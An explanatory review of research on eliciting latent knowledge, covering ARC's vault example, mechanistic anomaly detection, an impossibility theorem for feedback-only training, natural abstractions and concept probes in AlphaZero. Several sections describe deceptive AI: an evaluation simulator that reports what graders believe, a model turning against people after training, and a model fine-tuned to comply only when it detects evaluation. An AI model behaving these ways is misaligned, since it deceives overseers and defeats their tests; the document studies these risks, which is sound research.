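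The trainers start with situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. The forecasts for these situations share a specific pattern: millions of pixels form a diamond, different cameras show it from consistent angles, and it stays much the same over time. The trainers then look for a mechanistic explanation, which accounts for this pattern using the predictor's weights and inputs. It isn't enough to say that training made the predictor match reality. When the predictor forecasts a diamond for a new plan, the trainers check whether the same explanation applies.

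Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. The mechanistic method can therefore flag an input that looks ordinary, or pass one that looks strange.

Suppose the diamond normally keeps appearing on camera because the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but now because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. If the thief rigs the camera, the picture no longer depends on light from the diamond. Even an atom-by-atom copy would be an anomaly. The diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here somebody has caused a huge disturbance and arranged for the result to look the same. Christiano suggested that we could define the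 diamond as not stolen if it keeps appearing for the usual reason.

With this approach, nobody has to find the concept of a diamond inside the predictor or write a translation into human terms, so an ontology mismatch matters less, provided somebody can find the explanation. Christiano hoped the method would also detect a model that behaves well in training and later turns against people, since different mechanisms might produce its behaviour in the two cases. A former ARC researcher has questioned this, because such a model could act for the same reason throughout, to gain the most power in the long term.

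### Arguments that fall short of proof

If a predictor simulates physics in detail, nobody can expect to prove from its weights that a diamond will probably still be there a moment later. ARC instead wanted a theory of heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity from whatever structure people have noticed. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be overturned when somebody notices more structure. Filan (2023), who interviewed ARC's Mark Xu, explained that a formal account of such reasoning might let researchers define mechanistic anomalies mathematically.

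A standard example is twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by two. A number near a million has about a 1 in 14 chance of being prime. If we presume that n and n + 2 are independent, the chance that both are prime is about 1 in 190. But n + 2 is odd whenever n is odd, which doubles the estimate. Accounting for divisibility by 3 then lowers it somewhat. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, yet arguments like this give good estimates of how common they are.

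For a neural network, a heuristic argument can start with the distribution of inputs and work forward through the layers. At each layer, it estimates the average of each value and how the values vary together, using the estimates from the previous layer. ARC hoped a much better version could explain why a predictor keeps forecasting a diamond.

### When an unusual reason is a good one

A real predictor may have many reasons for forecasting a diamond. Tampering may be one of them, since it can have a small probability even in carefully chosen training data. Christiano proposed choosing a number, ε, larger than the share of training forecasts that bad reasons could explain. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the forecasts might then be the full set of good ones. A new plan passes only if every such set explains its forecast.

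The following table uses invented numbers, with ε set to 0.1 per cent.

| Why the diamond appears on camera | Training data with many robberies | Training data with very few |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 99.94% |
| The vault stops a robber | 9.99% | 0.05% |
| Somebody tampers with the camera | 0.01% | 0.01% |

When the data includes many robberies, the two reasons other than tampering account for 99.99 per cent of the forecasts, so the method rejects a plan that relies on tampering. The two reasons other than the vault's defences account for only about 90 per cent, so the method accepts a plan that stops a robber. When the data includes very few robberies, however, the two reasons other than the defences account for 99.95 per cent, so the method rejects a successful defence as if it were tampering.

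This is a serious problem because the owner wants the vault's AI to find defences that nobody has thought of. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that important cases typically involve people wanting something done for an unusual reason.

Christiano suggested using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and checking whether it agrees with the camera for the usual reason. In training, the two agree because both depend on the diamond being there. This is still true when the vault defends the diamond in a new way, but after tampering they agree only because the robber has faked both readings. ARC mostly put this idea aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work. The method might also give false alarms if a robber attacked the sensors and the vault successfully defended them, because their agreement would then depend on the vault's actions as well as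 on the diamond.

All of this depends on finding the explanations, and Christiano thought there was a good chance that this would be impossible. He remained optimistic partly because, in the cases where his methods for finding explanations failed, gradient descent also seemed unable to learn an honest reporter, even with correct labels. Any approach to ELK might therefore fail in those cases.

ARC had hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard, but had not done so by the end of 2022. It had a more specific plan, but Christiano acknowledged that it still lacked an adequate definition of an explanation. It also had no proof that the problem was unsolvable.

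### Experiments and a new goal

Christiano also encouraged experiments, because existing models offer hard anomaly-detection problems, though not hard cases of ELK. For example, researchers can give a model a backdoor, which makes it behave differently when a hidden trigger appears, then test whether a method can detect when the backdoor is responsible for an output. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested the approach on deliberately modified datasets. It suggests discarding flagged episodes or investigating them further.

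*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports very good detection on many tasks, though not all. But none of its mechanistic methods consistently did better than simpler ones that use only a model's activations. The researchers also found it fairly easy to detect images designed to fool a classifier, but did not test whether somebody could design images to fool the detectors too. These results suggest that anomaly detection can be useful, but they don't show that explanations add much to it.

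ARC's own work moved further from the report's vault example. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes ELK as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models. By then, ARC had organised its work around what it calls the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that, for any neural network, an algorithm can estimate the average output by analysing the network's structure at least as well as by running the network on random inputs.

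ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a review of its work in 2025, states the goal more precisely. The algorithm receives an explanation of the network's structure and produces an estimate, G. It should satisfy:

(G − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

Here ε sets the required precision, and the algorithm may take about as long as running the network on 1/ε² random inputs. The full conjecture requires this accuracy on average over many related questions, because otherwise the explanation could contain the answer. The explanation may be as large as the network and as hard for people to understand, since only the algorithm has to use it.

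Such an algorithm could help with failures that are too rare to appear in testing. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million probability. A catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so finding one by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ attempts. Someone who understood this structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about three million samples in total. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe.

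This plan also needs a detector that recognises catastrophes, and a sufficiently capable model might fool it, much as one might fool the SmartVault's cameras. *Competing with sampling* mostly leaves that problem for later. The newer work is therefore an attempt to develop tools that a solution to ELK might need. Even if it succeeds, those tools would not by themselves produce an honest report about the diamond.

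The tools have improved somewhat. In its work on language models, described in the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC found that methods that look inside a model did worse than other approaches but better than simple random sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that is substantially more efficient than sampling for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network. However, the method applies to untrained networks, whose weights are still random. ARC has since launched another contest to improve its algorithms for these random networks.

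*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by an ARC researcher, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the programme and says it is mostly "on the back burner". Nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the researcher could not explain how it would work. Scrambled programs, which made some contest entries fail, are still a concern. ARC hopes to deal with them by recording a network's structure as it forms throughout training, instead of trying to understand only the finished network.

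Christiano has returned to lead ARC, and in *Returning to ARC* (2026) he describes its programme as two bets. He thinks the first, that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, is very likely to be true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals at about 10 per cent, and thinks that if the programme fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. He still believes that explanations could help trainers reward a model according to the causes of what the cameras show. ARC has spent little time on that idea recently because he expects the main difficulty to be finding explanations at all.

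## Can it be proved that feedback is not enough?

By the end of 2022, ARC had neither a solution to ELK nor a proof that none exists. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which Friedl and colleagues published in June 2026, proves a narrower claim. If developers can only grade an AI agent's answers, they can't guarantee that it is honest unless they have some further reason to expect training to produce an honest agent.

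### A weather reporter

The proof uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with three kinds of node. Chance nodes stand for facts about the world, decision nodes for an agent's choices, and utility nodes for its reward. The diagram has a probability table for every node except the decision nodes. The agent fills in the decision nodes with a policy, which gives its choices for each thing it might observe.

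One of the paper's examples is an AI weather reporter. The developers can see certain measurements (the observable variables) but not whether the sun is shining (a latent variable), so they can score the reporter's answer only on what they see. These terms describe what the developers can see, and the agent may have information that they lack.

Developers can train the agent under some conditions but not all. A new condition, such as a faulty instrument, is represented by replacing some of the diagram's probability tables. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map from conditions to policies, so the definition covers its behavior under conditions it has never encountered. An agent is robustly capable on a set of conditions if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward under each of them. A training strategy combines a reward that depends only on observable variables with a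 procedure for collecting data and retraining the agent. The strategy solves ELK if it produces a robustly capable agent that answers honestly, even about latent variables.

### Truth and honesty

An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the agent considers most likely. Friedl and colleagues therefore use two diagrams, one for the world as it is and one for the world as the agent believes it to be.

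They illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on his linesmen to tell him whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time. When they make a mistake and the referee repeats it, he is honest but not truthful, because he lacks information. A second referee has linesmen who are always right, but he wrongly believes that somebody has bribed them. When he overrules a correct call because of this belief, he too is honest but not truthful.

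Truthfulness and honesty coincide if the agent is capable enough and has enough information to settle the question, meaning that an accurate model would give the right answer a probability of 1. Richens and Everitt, two of Friedl's co-authors, had already shown that an agent's model of the world approaches the truth as its reward approaches the maximum under every condition. A capable enough agent's model must therefore give the right answer a probability above one half, so its best guess is always correct and the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. This holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the state of the world and the agent's answer affects only its reward.

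Few weather forecasts meet the first requirement, but rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even when that requirement isn't met. Suppose the reporter thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of sun, 30 per cent of rain and 10 per cent of fog, and earns one point for a correct answer. It expects 0.6 points for saying "sun" and at most 0.3 for anything else, so it does best by giving its honest best guess. Developers could therefore reward honesty this way if they could always recognise the truth, but ELK concerns questions where they can't.

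### Mistakes that an agent can learn

Friedl and colleagues add a node for the evaluator, which may be a person or another mechanism. The evaluator forms a best guess and rewards the agent for matching it. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator, and ARC's human simulator is the version in which the evaluator is a person.

If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent knows, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Random errors aren't learnable, because the agent can't predict them. This result formalizes ARC's comparison, in which the human simulator outscored the honest reporter whenever people made systematic errors. But the result applies only to agents that earn the maximum reward. An honest agent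 that loses a few points because of a rare evaluator mistake is not robustly capable by this definition, but real training might still produce it.

### The impossibility theorem

The main theorem rules out these mistakes by assuming that the evaluator rewards its own best guess and that this guess is always right under the training conditions, though it would be wrong under at least one other condition. The theorem also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, training might produce any of them. Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

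The proof compares two goals. One rewards the agent for giving the most likely answer based on everything it observes, and the other rewards it for matching the evaluator. Since the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same policies are best for both goals under every training condition.

An agent that has an accurate model of the world and pursues the second goal under all conditions earns the maximum reward throughout training. It therefore counts as robustly capable, and an indifferent strategy may produce it. Under the condition where the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the evaluator's answer even though its own model supports a different one.

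The weather reporter, with some invented details added, shows how this could happen. Suppose the developers judge the weather from a light sensor, while the agent also has satellite images. After training, somebody leaves a lamp shining on the sensor.

| Situation | Evaluator's best guess | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: sun, sensor reads bright | Sunny | Sunny | Sunny |
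| Training: cloud, sensor reads dark | Cloudy | Cloudy | Cloudy |
| Later: cloud, lamp on the sensor | Sunny | Cloudy | Sunny |

Both agents get perfect scores in training, and more days with a working sensor would not distinguish them. Friedl and colleagues treat this as a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

Developers could separate the two agents by training with the lamp on and rewarding the right answer. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) relies on this kind of remedy. The remedy assumes that once developers have found situations that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute, they can train in them, and that the reward in those situations is reliable. For a latent variable, the second assumption is harder to satisfy, because the two agents answer differently only when the evaluator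 is wrong.

### How much depends on indifference

The paper's abstract states, without mentioning indifference, that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest agent. But the formal theorem needs the indifference assumption, and the proof relies mostly on it. If a strategy might produce any agent that does perfectly in training, finding one such agent that is dishonest is enough to show that the strategy might fail.

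The same reasoning applies to ARC's reporter that says "banana" in 2022, provided the training conditions don't include 2022. The theorem gives no reason to think training is more likely to produce the evaluation simulator than the banana reporter. To show that, we still need arguments like ARC's about which reporter is shorter or faster.

The theorem also rules out only strategies that are certain to produce an honest agent. A strategy that produced one 999 times out of 1,000 would be consistent with it, and so would one that almost always failed. The theorem does not apply if the developers know that their training method favours honest agents. ARC tried to make training favour them by penalising length and computation. The theorem also does not cover methods that inspect an agent's internal activity, which Friedl and colleagues suggest using to provide feedback.

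Testing the finished agent is a less promising way round the theorem, since an evaluation simulator passes every test that the evaluator grades by best guess. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a related result in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. If a model can detect signs that it is being evaluated, a finite set of tests can only narrow it down to a class of models that behave alike in those tests but may behave differently elsewhere. As an example, he fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when the prompt clearly signalled an evaluation. Its behaviour changed when the prompt only implied one. This shows that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Santos-Grueiro still considers tests useful for finding specific failures, but thinks that verifying alignment would require evidence beyond a model's inputs and outputs.

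### The same concepts on both sides

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's diagram has the same variables as the real one, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. The agent has its own node for sunshine and can answer a question about it without translation. It may still call a cloudy day sunny, so an imitator can pass training even without an ontology mismatch.

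The evaluator in the theorem is also better informed than the person in ARC's example. It has an accurate model of the world and makes mistakes only because it can't see everything. ARC's person might also lack the physics needed to understand an attack on the camera. The theorem therefore shows a risk of imitation in a setting easier in two respects than the one ARC studied.

ARC's diagnosis can still explain why a preference for simple agents might fail to break the tie between the honest agent and the imitator. If the developers knew that this preference would favour the honest agent, as it might with shared variables, the strategy would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply.

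A mismatch also makes it unclear what an honest answer is, even before any question about training arises. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the value the agent considers most probable, which makes sense only if the variable appears in the agent's model. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in that model. ARC tried to avoid this problem, rather than solve it, by restricting itself to questions with clear answers.

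### Rewarding honest reports

Economists have ways to get people to reveal private information. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues explain why this doesn't solve ELK. The auction works because the bidders have fixed preferences and the auctioneer hands over the object. In ELK, training shapes the agent's preferences, and the agent should remain honest after training, when nobody rewards its answers.

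Two recent proposals use rewards of this kind for language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction, which scores a model's answer by how much it helps predict the answers of others. The method scores several responses to each question, then trains a model to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest. The paper proves that these scores give models an incentive to report what they believe, without anybody supplying correct answers. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The paper proves that, under its assumptions and with a large enough group, honest answers receive higher rewards on average than sycophantic ones, which tell users what they want to hear.

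These results could help where the evaluator's judgement is unreliable. But they concern which answers earn the most reward, while the impossibility theorem concerns what an agent does once it has learned to earn that reward. An agent could learn to be honest or to say whatever scores well with its peers, and these two behaviours might differ under new conditions.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) relies more openly on generalisation. It trains a language model with labels for different levels of oversight, then prompts it to answer as if for an "ideal" evaluator. The model is meant to continue the pattern beyond the best oversight it has seen, but it might instead treat the ideal evaluator as the best one from training, which would also be consistent with the training data.

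### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Developers can learn more from feedback if they know what the evaluator believed when giving it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an early experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people believed it was grasping it. Developers who ignore this belief would conclude that people like the hand to be in front of the ball, while those who account for it would correctly conclude that people want it to grasp the ball.

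Lang and Forré describe behaviour by the strength of various features, and assume that people assign a value to each. The true worth of the behaviour and the feedback it receives are then:

worth = Σ (actual strength of feature × value of feature)

feedback = Σ (believed strength of feature × value of feature)

Suppose the two features are "grasps the ball" and "is only in front of it". An evaluator who believes the hand is grasping the ball gives a score of 1, which fixes the value of grasping at 1 but leaves the value of being in front unknown. If a side view convinces the evaluator that another hand is only in front, and they give it 0, both values are known. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations linearly span the combinations of features that can occur.

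This is a positive result, but it starts from information that ELK is supposed to provide. Calculating the value of the robot's behaviour requires knowing whether it grasped the ball. The basic theory assumes that the developers know both how behaviour maps onto human features and what the evaluator believes. To relax this assumption, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of large pretrained models, provided that a linear translation connects them to human features. The method would then depend on a fairly simple correspondence between the model's concepts and human ones, which ARC feared might not exist.

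### A target for unobserved facts

Francis Rhys Ward, another of Friedl's co-authors, worked on *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which tries to give training a definite target even for facts nobody observes. Its method records most of the training text as reports that somebody made a claim, separate from statements that the claim is true. Whenever the predictor explains why somebody made a claim, it must consider the claim's truth as one possible cause. Developers can then ask about the fact itself instead of what people would say.

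The training objective has a single best solution, which is to give every statement the probability that follows from the data and a prior. A predictor that reports what people would say scores worse wherever their answer differs from this probability. The strategy is therefore meant to favor honest predictors over imitative ones.

However, a predictor might learn to treat "the claim is true" as meaning roughly "people would accept the claim". The paper argues that the predictor should learn the intended meaning instead, because a single fact can explain many different reports, measurements and contradictions, while a distorted meaning would take extra description and fit the evidence less well. It presents this as an unproven premise that needs testing. ARC's counterexamples give reason for doubt because they describe worlds in which the honest translation has the longer description.

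The paper's safety theorem also deals in probabilities. It considers predictors that would cause serious harm even behind a safeguard that blocks risky outputs, and bounds the chance that training produces one:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training loss before training begins, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. For example, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that both numbers should be small, partly because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, but it does not measure either. The impossibility theorem treats every successful agent as possible, whereas this bound would be useful only if somebody could estimate how often training produces dangerous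 predictors.

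## Do trained networks use concepts like ours?

Friedl and colleagues' theorem holds even when a machine shares all its concepts with the people who evaluate it, but ARC's diagnosis requires a predictor whose concepts have no simple human counterpart. In 2021 ARC could only guess how common such predictors would be. Researchers have since compared the internals of many networks with one another and with lists of human concepts.

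### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth expected trained networks' concepts to match ours more closely than ARC feared. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many different minds and machines will learn roughly the same high-level concepts, because the same summaries of the world help with many predictions. If this is right, a predictor trained on camera footage should contain something that corresponds to "diamond", and people could look for it directly.

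Wentworth applied this idea to the vault in *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK?* He starts with the predictor's probabilities for the video frames X₁, …, Xₙ, which are correlated because they show the same room. He then looks for a summary, F(X), such that most of the frames are approximately independent once you know it. The summary includes the diamond's appearance, because a scratch visible in one frame will be visible in many others. It also includes the way the diamond's position in two successive frames predicts its position in the next. It leaves out anything that appears only in frames 192 and 193.

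Now suppose a thief puts up a screen showing a picture of the diamond without the scratch. Seeing the scratch in the early frames then doesn't help predict the later ones, so the two diamonds count as separate abstractions. This would reveal the swap without anyone having to label it, but it works only if the copy is imperfect. If the thief reproduces the scratch, the early frames do help predict the later ones, and ARC was worried about thieves at least that careful.

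Wentworth also doubted that the predictor would always know where the real diamond was. It only has to forecast the picture on the screen, so an efficient predictor might never compute what happens behind it. He suggested that people could run the simulation forward themselves, using the rules of motion the predictor had learned. ELK doesn't require that, since an honest reporter only has to report what the predictor knows. Another obstacle is that F(X) mixes the diamond, the wall and the lighting together, and Wentworth had not worked out the mathematics for separating them.

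In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different latent variables, and prove when one agent's variables can always be expressed in terms of the other's. Roughly, a variable qualifies if it accounts for the correlations between parts of the data and can be worked out from any one of those parts. Suppose somebody flips a biased coin 2,000 times. The bias explains why the first thousand flips resemble the second thousand, and either thousand is enough to estimate it closely. Any other model that predicts the flips equally well must therefore contain the bias in some form.

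The vault doesn't fit this theorem well. People and the predictor make different predictions about plans that people can't follow. Also, if a perfect screen hides the pedestal, nobody can tell from the later footage whether the diamond is there, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a translation for the fact the owner most wants to know.

*Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's programme, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that his mathematics describes them. The first could be true even if the second is wrong. A reader of *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* pointed out that abstractions can be useful without being unique, since rival schools of scientists explain the same phenomenon in different ways. The small transformers that learned planetary orbits are an example, since some represented forces and others ellipses. The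 reader remained hopeful because an AI with enough useful abstractions would probably have ours, though someone would still have to find them among the rest.

### Do networks agree with one another?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The paper treats images and text as projections of the same underlying world, like the shadows in Plato's cave.

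Much of the evidence comes from testing whether different models represent the same items as similar. Researchers give photographs to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model. For each photograph and its caption, they list the items that each model represents as most similar to it, and calculate the fraction that appear on both lists. For example, if each list has ten items and three appear on both, the overlap is 0.3. Huh and colleagues found that models become more alike by such measures as they get better at their tasks.

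Later work has narrowed the claim. Larger models can look more alike partly by chance, so Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected the measures for this. The overlap between neighbours still grew with model size, but most of the growth disappeared on centred kernel alignment, which compares the similarities across a whole dataset at once. They concluded that models converge on which things are close together but not on the overall arrangement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that switching between these measures changes both the scale of the structure and the kind of thing being compared, which makes the difference in results hard to interpret. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange the possible standards of agreement in a mathematical ordering, with the original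 hypothesis at the top and the overlap between neighbours near the bottom.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the overlap also falls as researchers add more images and captions. This makes sense if the models share only coarse distinctions. Among a thousand photographs, a husky's nearest neighbours may be the few other dogs, and both models can agree on that. Among a million, they will be other huskies, so the models have to agree on much finer details. The same paper found that better language models no longer align better with vision once recent models are included. However, some of the disagreement comes from the test, which accepts only one photograph for each caption even though many may suit it.

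Coarse agreement would not help the owner of the vault much, because the reporter has to distinguish a diamond from a good fake that looks nearly the same. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) similarly objects that these measures don't show where alignment fails, and that the hard cases involve small differences in meaning. The networks could also share concepts with one another but not with people. Where they do share human concepts, one reason may be that people took the photographs and wrote the captions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the results may mean only that large datasets lead models to the same useful structures, without bringing them closer to reality.

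### Human concepts in a self-taught chess player

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games in its training data, so any human concepts inside it must have come from the game.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts with linear probes, which estimate a concept's value from a weighted sum of the activity in one layer of the network. They took concepts from Stockfish, a strong conventional chess program, and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on others. For many concepts, the probes did badly on the raw board and on an untrained network, but well on the trained one. During training, the piece values implied by AlphaZero's judgements of who was winning also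 came close to those people use.

This is better evidence for Wentworth's view than the comparisons between networks, because it compares a network directly with people. But the match was incomplete. As AlphaZero got stronger, its activity became less correlated with Stockfish's measure of threats. When McGrath and colleagues split the activity into recurring patterns without choosing the concepts in advance, they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

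In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found a similar decline in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Their probes detected six human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers, but typically only 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the network drifts towards "alien" representations. It may instead discard concepts it has finished using, since the last layers only have to choose a move. McGrath and colleagues thought that AlphaZero's later layers might be doing this, or might be computing features missing from their list. A probe for a human concept can't distinguish these explanations, because it fails in both cases.

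These researchers could also check those probes in any position, however strange, because a short program can determine whether a queen is under attack. The vault's owner can't do the same, because nobody can write a program that determines whether the diamond is still there after a plan that people don't understand.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. Before choosing a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and a worse one it had considered, and searched for a vector v that satisfied:

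v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's internal activity at step t of the better and worse continuations. The vector therefore represents something the preferred plan has more of. Among the vectors that satisfy the inequality, the method favours one with few non-zero entries, to leave out irrelevant detail. The researchers also reversed the inequality to find things that a plan avoids.

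Many of these vectors represent familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. To test whether a concept was novel, they checked whether they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from activity in AlphaZero's games than from activity in human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of those remaining. At those rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

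In a position illustrating one of the surviving concepts, a grandmaster moves a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves it further forward, lets a pawn chase it away, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. The extra bishop move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the black king. A few moves later, AlphaZero can give up its queen for two lesser pieces and have the better position. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the sacrifice would lose.

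Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
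| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because so few people took part. They also acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. When the researchers trained the earlier version of AlphaZero, they also trained it on random positions to check for general improvement, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

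The study suggests that people can understand some unfamiliar concepts, and that they can begin to use a concept before anybody can define it, since the researchers could not say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common. This is some support for ARC's hope that people might understand a model they could never have discovered. But the method kept only concepts that it could represent as a single direction in the network's activity and teach to another network, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. ARC was most worried about tangled computations with no short description, which such a method would be most likely to miss.

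Learning AlphaZero's concepts is also different from getting an honest answer about a human concept. A grandmaster who understands a new kind of sacrifice can test it by playing on and seeing who wins. But the vault's owner might learn a new concept from the predictor and still not know what it implies about whether the diamond is in the room.

### From text and chess to cameras

Language models offer plenty of apparent evidence that networks use human concepts. McGrath and colleagues point out that earlier examples, such as language models that reproduce the grammatical structure of sentences, came from networks trained on human data. Representing the distinctions that writers make helps a model predict what they write. By contrast, the SmartVault's predictor learns from cameras and actions, and its training rewards only accurate forecasts of footage.

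Evidence of a mismatch in language models would be more informative than evidence of a match. Lomasov and colleagues cite a finding by Shani and others that people and language models compress information differently. If training on human text doesn't produce human concepts, training on video is even less likely to. But people also learn about objects largely by watching and handling them, so a predictor might learn the concept of a diamond in much the same way.

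AlphaZero had no human games to learn from, but its input already specified which piece stood on which square, so it never had to discover that there were pieces. A predictor that receives only pixels has to discover the objects as well as the strategy.

Models that predict how actions change what a camera records would be a closer comparison. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) asks whether such models converge and describes the question as largely unexplored. Even if they do, the vault's owner would still need to know whether their shared concepts include a diamond that has gone out of view.

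## Do language models report what they know or what people would say?

A network can share people's concepts and still give them misleading answers. In his 2021 post *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, published before the ARC report, Christiano proposed testing whether a language model that answers honestly where people can check it will also be honest where they can't. Researchers would choose a kind of question whose answers they can check, leave it out of training, and then grade the model on it.

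### Leaving out one kind of question

Christiano's example is a model such as GPT-3 that has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. Predicting French well requires some understanding of grammar, definitions and tone. The researchers fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller dataset) to answer questions in English about French sentences. They pretend that people can look up grammar and definitions but can't judge tone.

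Asked whether an author is angry or sad, the resulting model might reply that "en colère" means "angry". Even people who can't judge tone can see that this is the wrong kind of answer. Christiano therefore suggested also rewarding the model for plausible answers about tone, so that training covers every cell of a grid except one:

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | trained | trained | trained |
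| Gives plausible answers | trained | trained | trained |
| Gives accurate answers | trained | trained | ? |

Bilingual speakers then grade the last cell. Since tone may be harder than grammar, they compare the model with one that was trained on tone. Christiano would have been most worried by a model whose answers about tone sound right but are false. He thought this result would seriously challenge the most optimistic views about alignment. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50 per cent.

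He thought a model like GPT-3 would fail in more ordinary ways before it failed by telling people what they wanted to hear. If existing models generalised well, the instrumental policy would become the main reason for pessimism. He also worried that the test might be too easy. The model has already seen text that resembles honest answers about French but none that resembles convincing nonsense about it, and honest answers would lose this advantage on questions nobody has ever answered. A program that plays StarCraft and learns to explain its games would avoid this problem, but the experiments that followed mostly used language models.

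Testing directly for the human simulator would require training a reporter on cases that people understand, then evaluating it on cases that would fool those people but not the model.

### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without human answers altogether. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, takes a yes-or-no question and records a model's activations (its internal activity) twice, once with "yes" added and once with "no". A linear probe turns these into two probabilities of truth, p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to minimise:

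(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for contradictory answers. The second term penalises a probe for assigning 0.5 to every answer. The hope is that truth is the feature of the activations that best fits this pattern. On ten language datasets, the method did better than asking the model directly.

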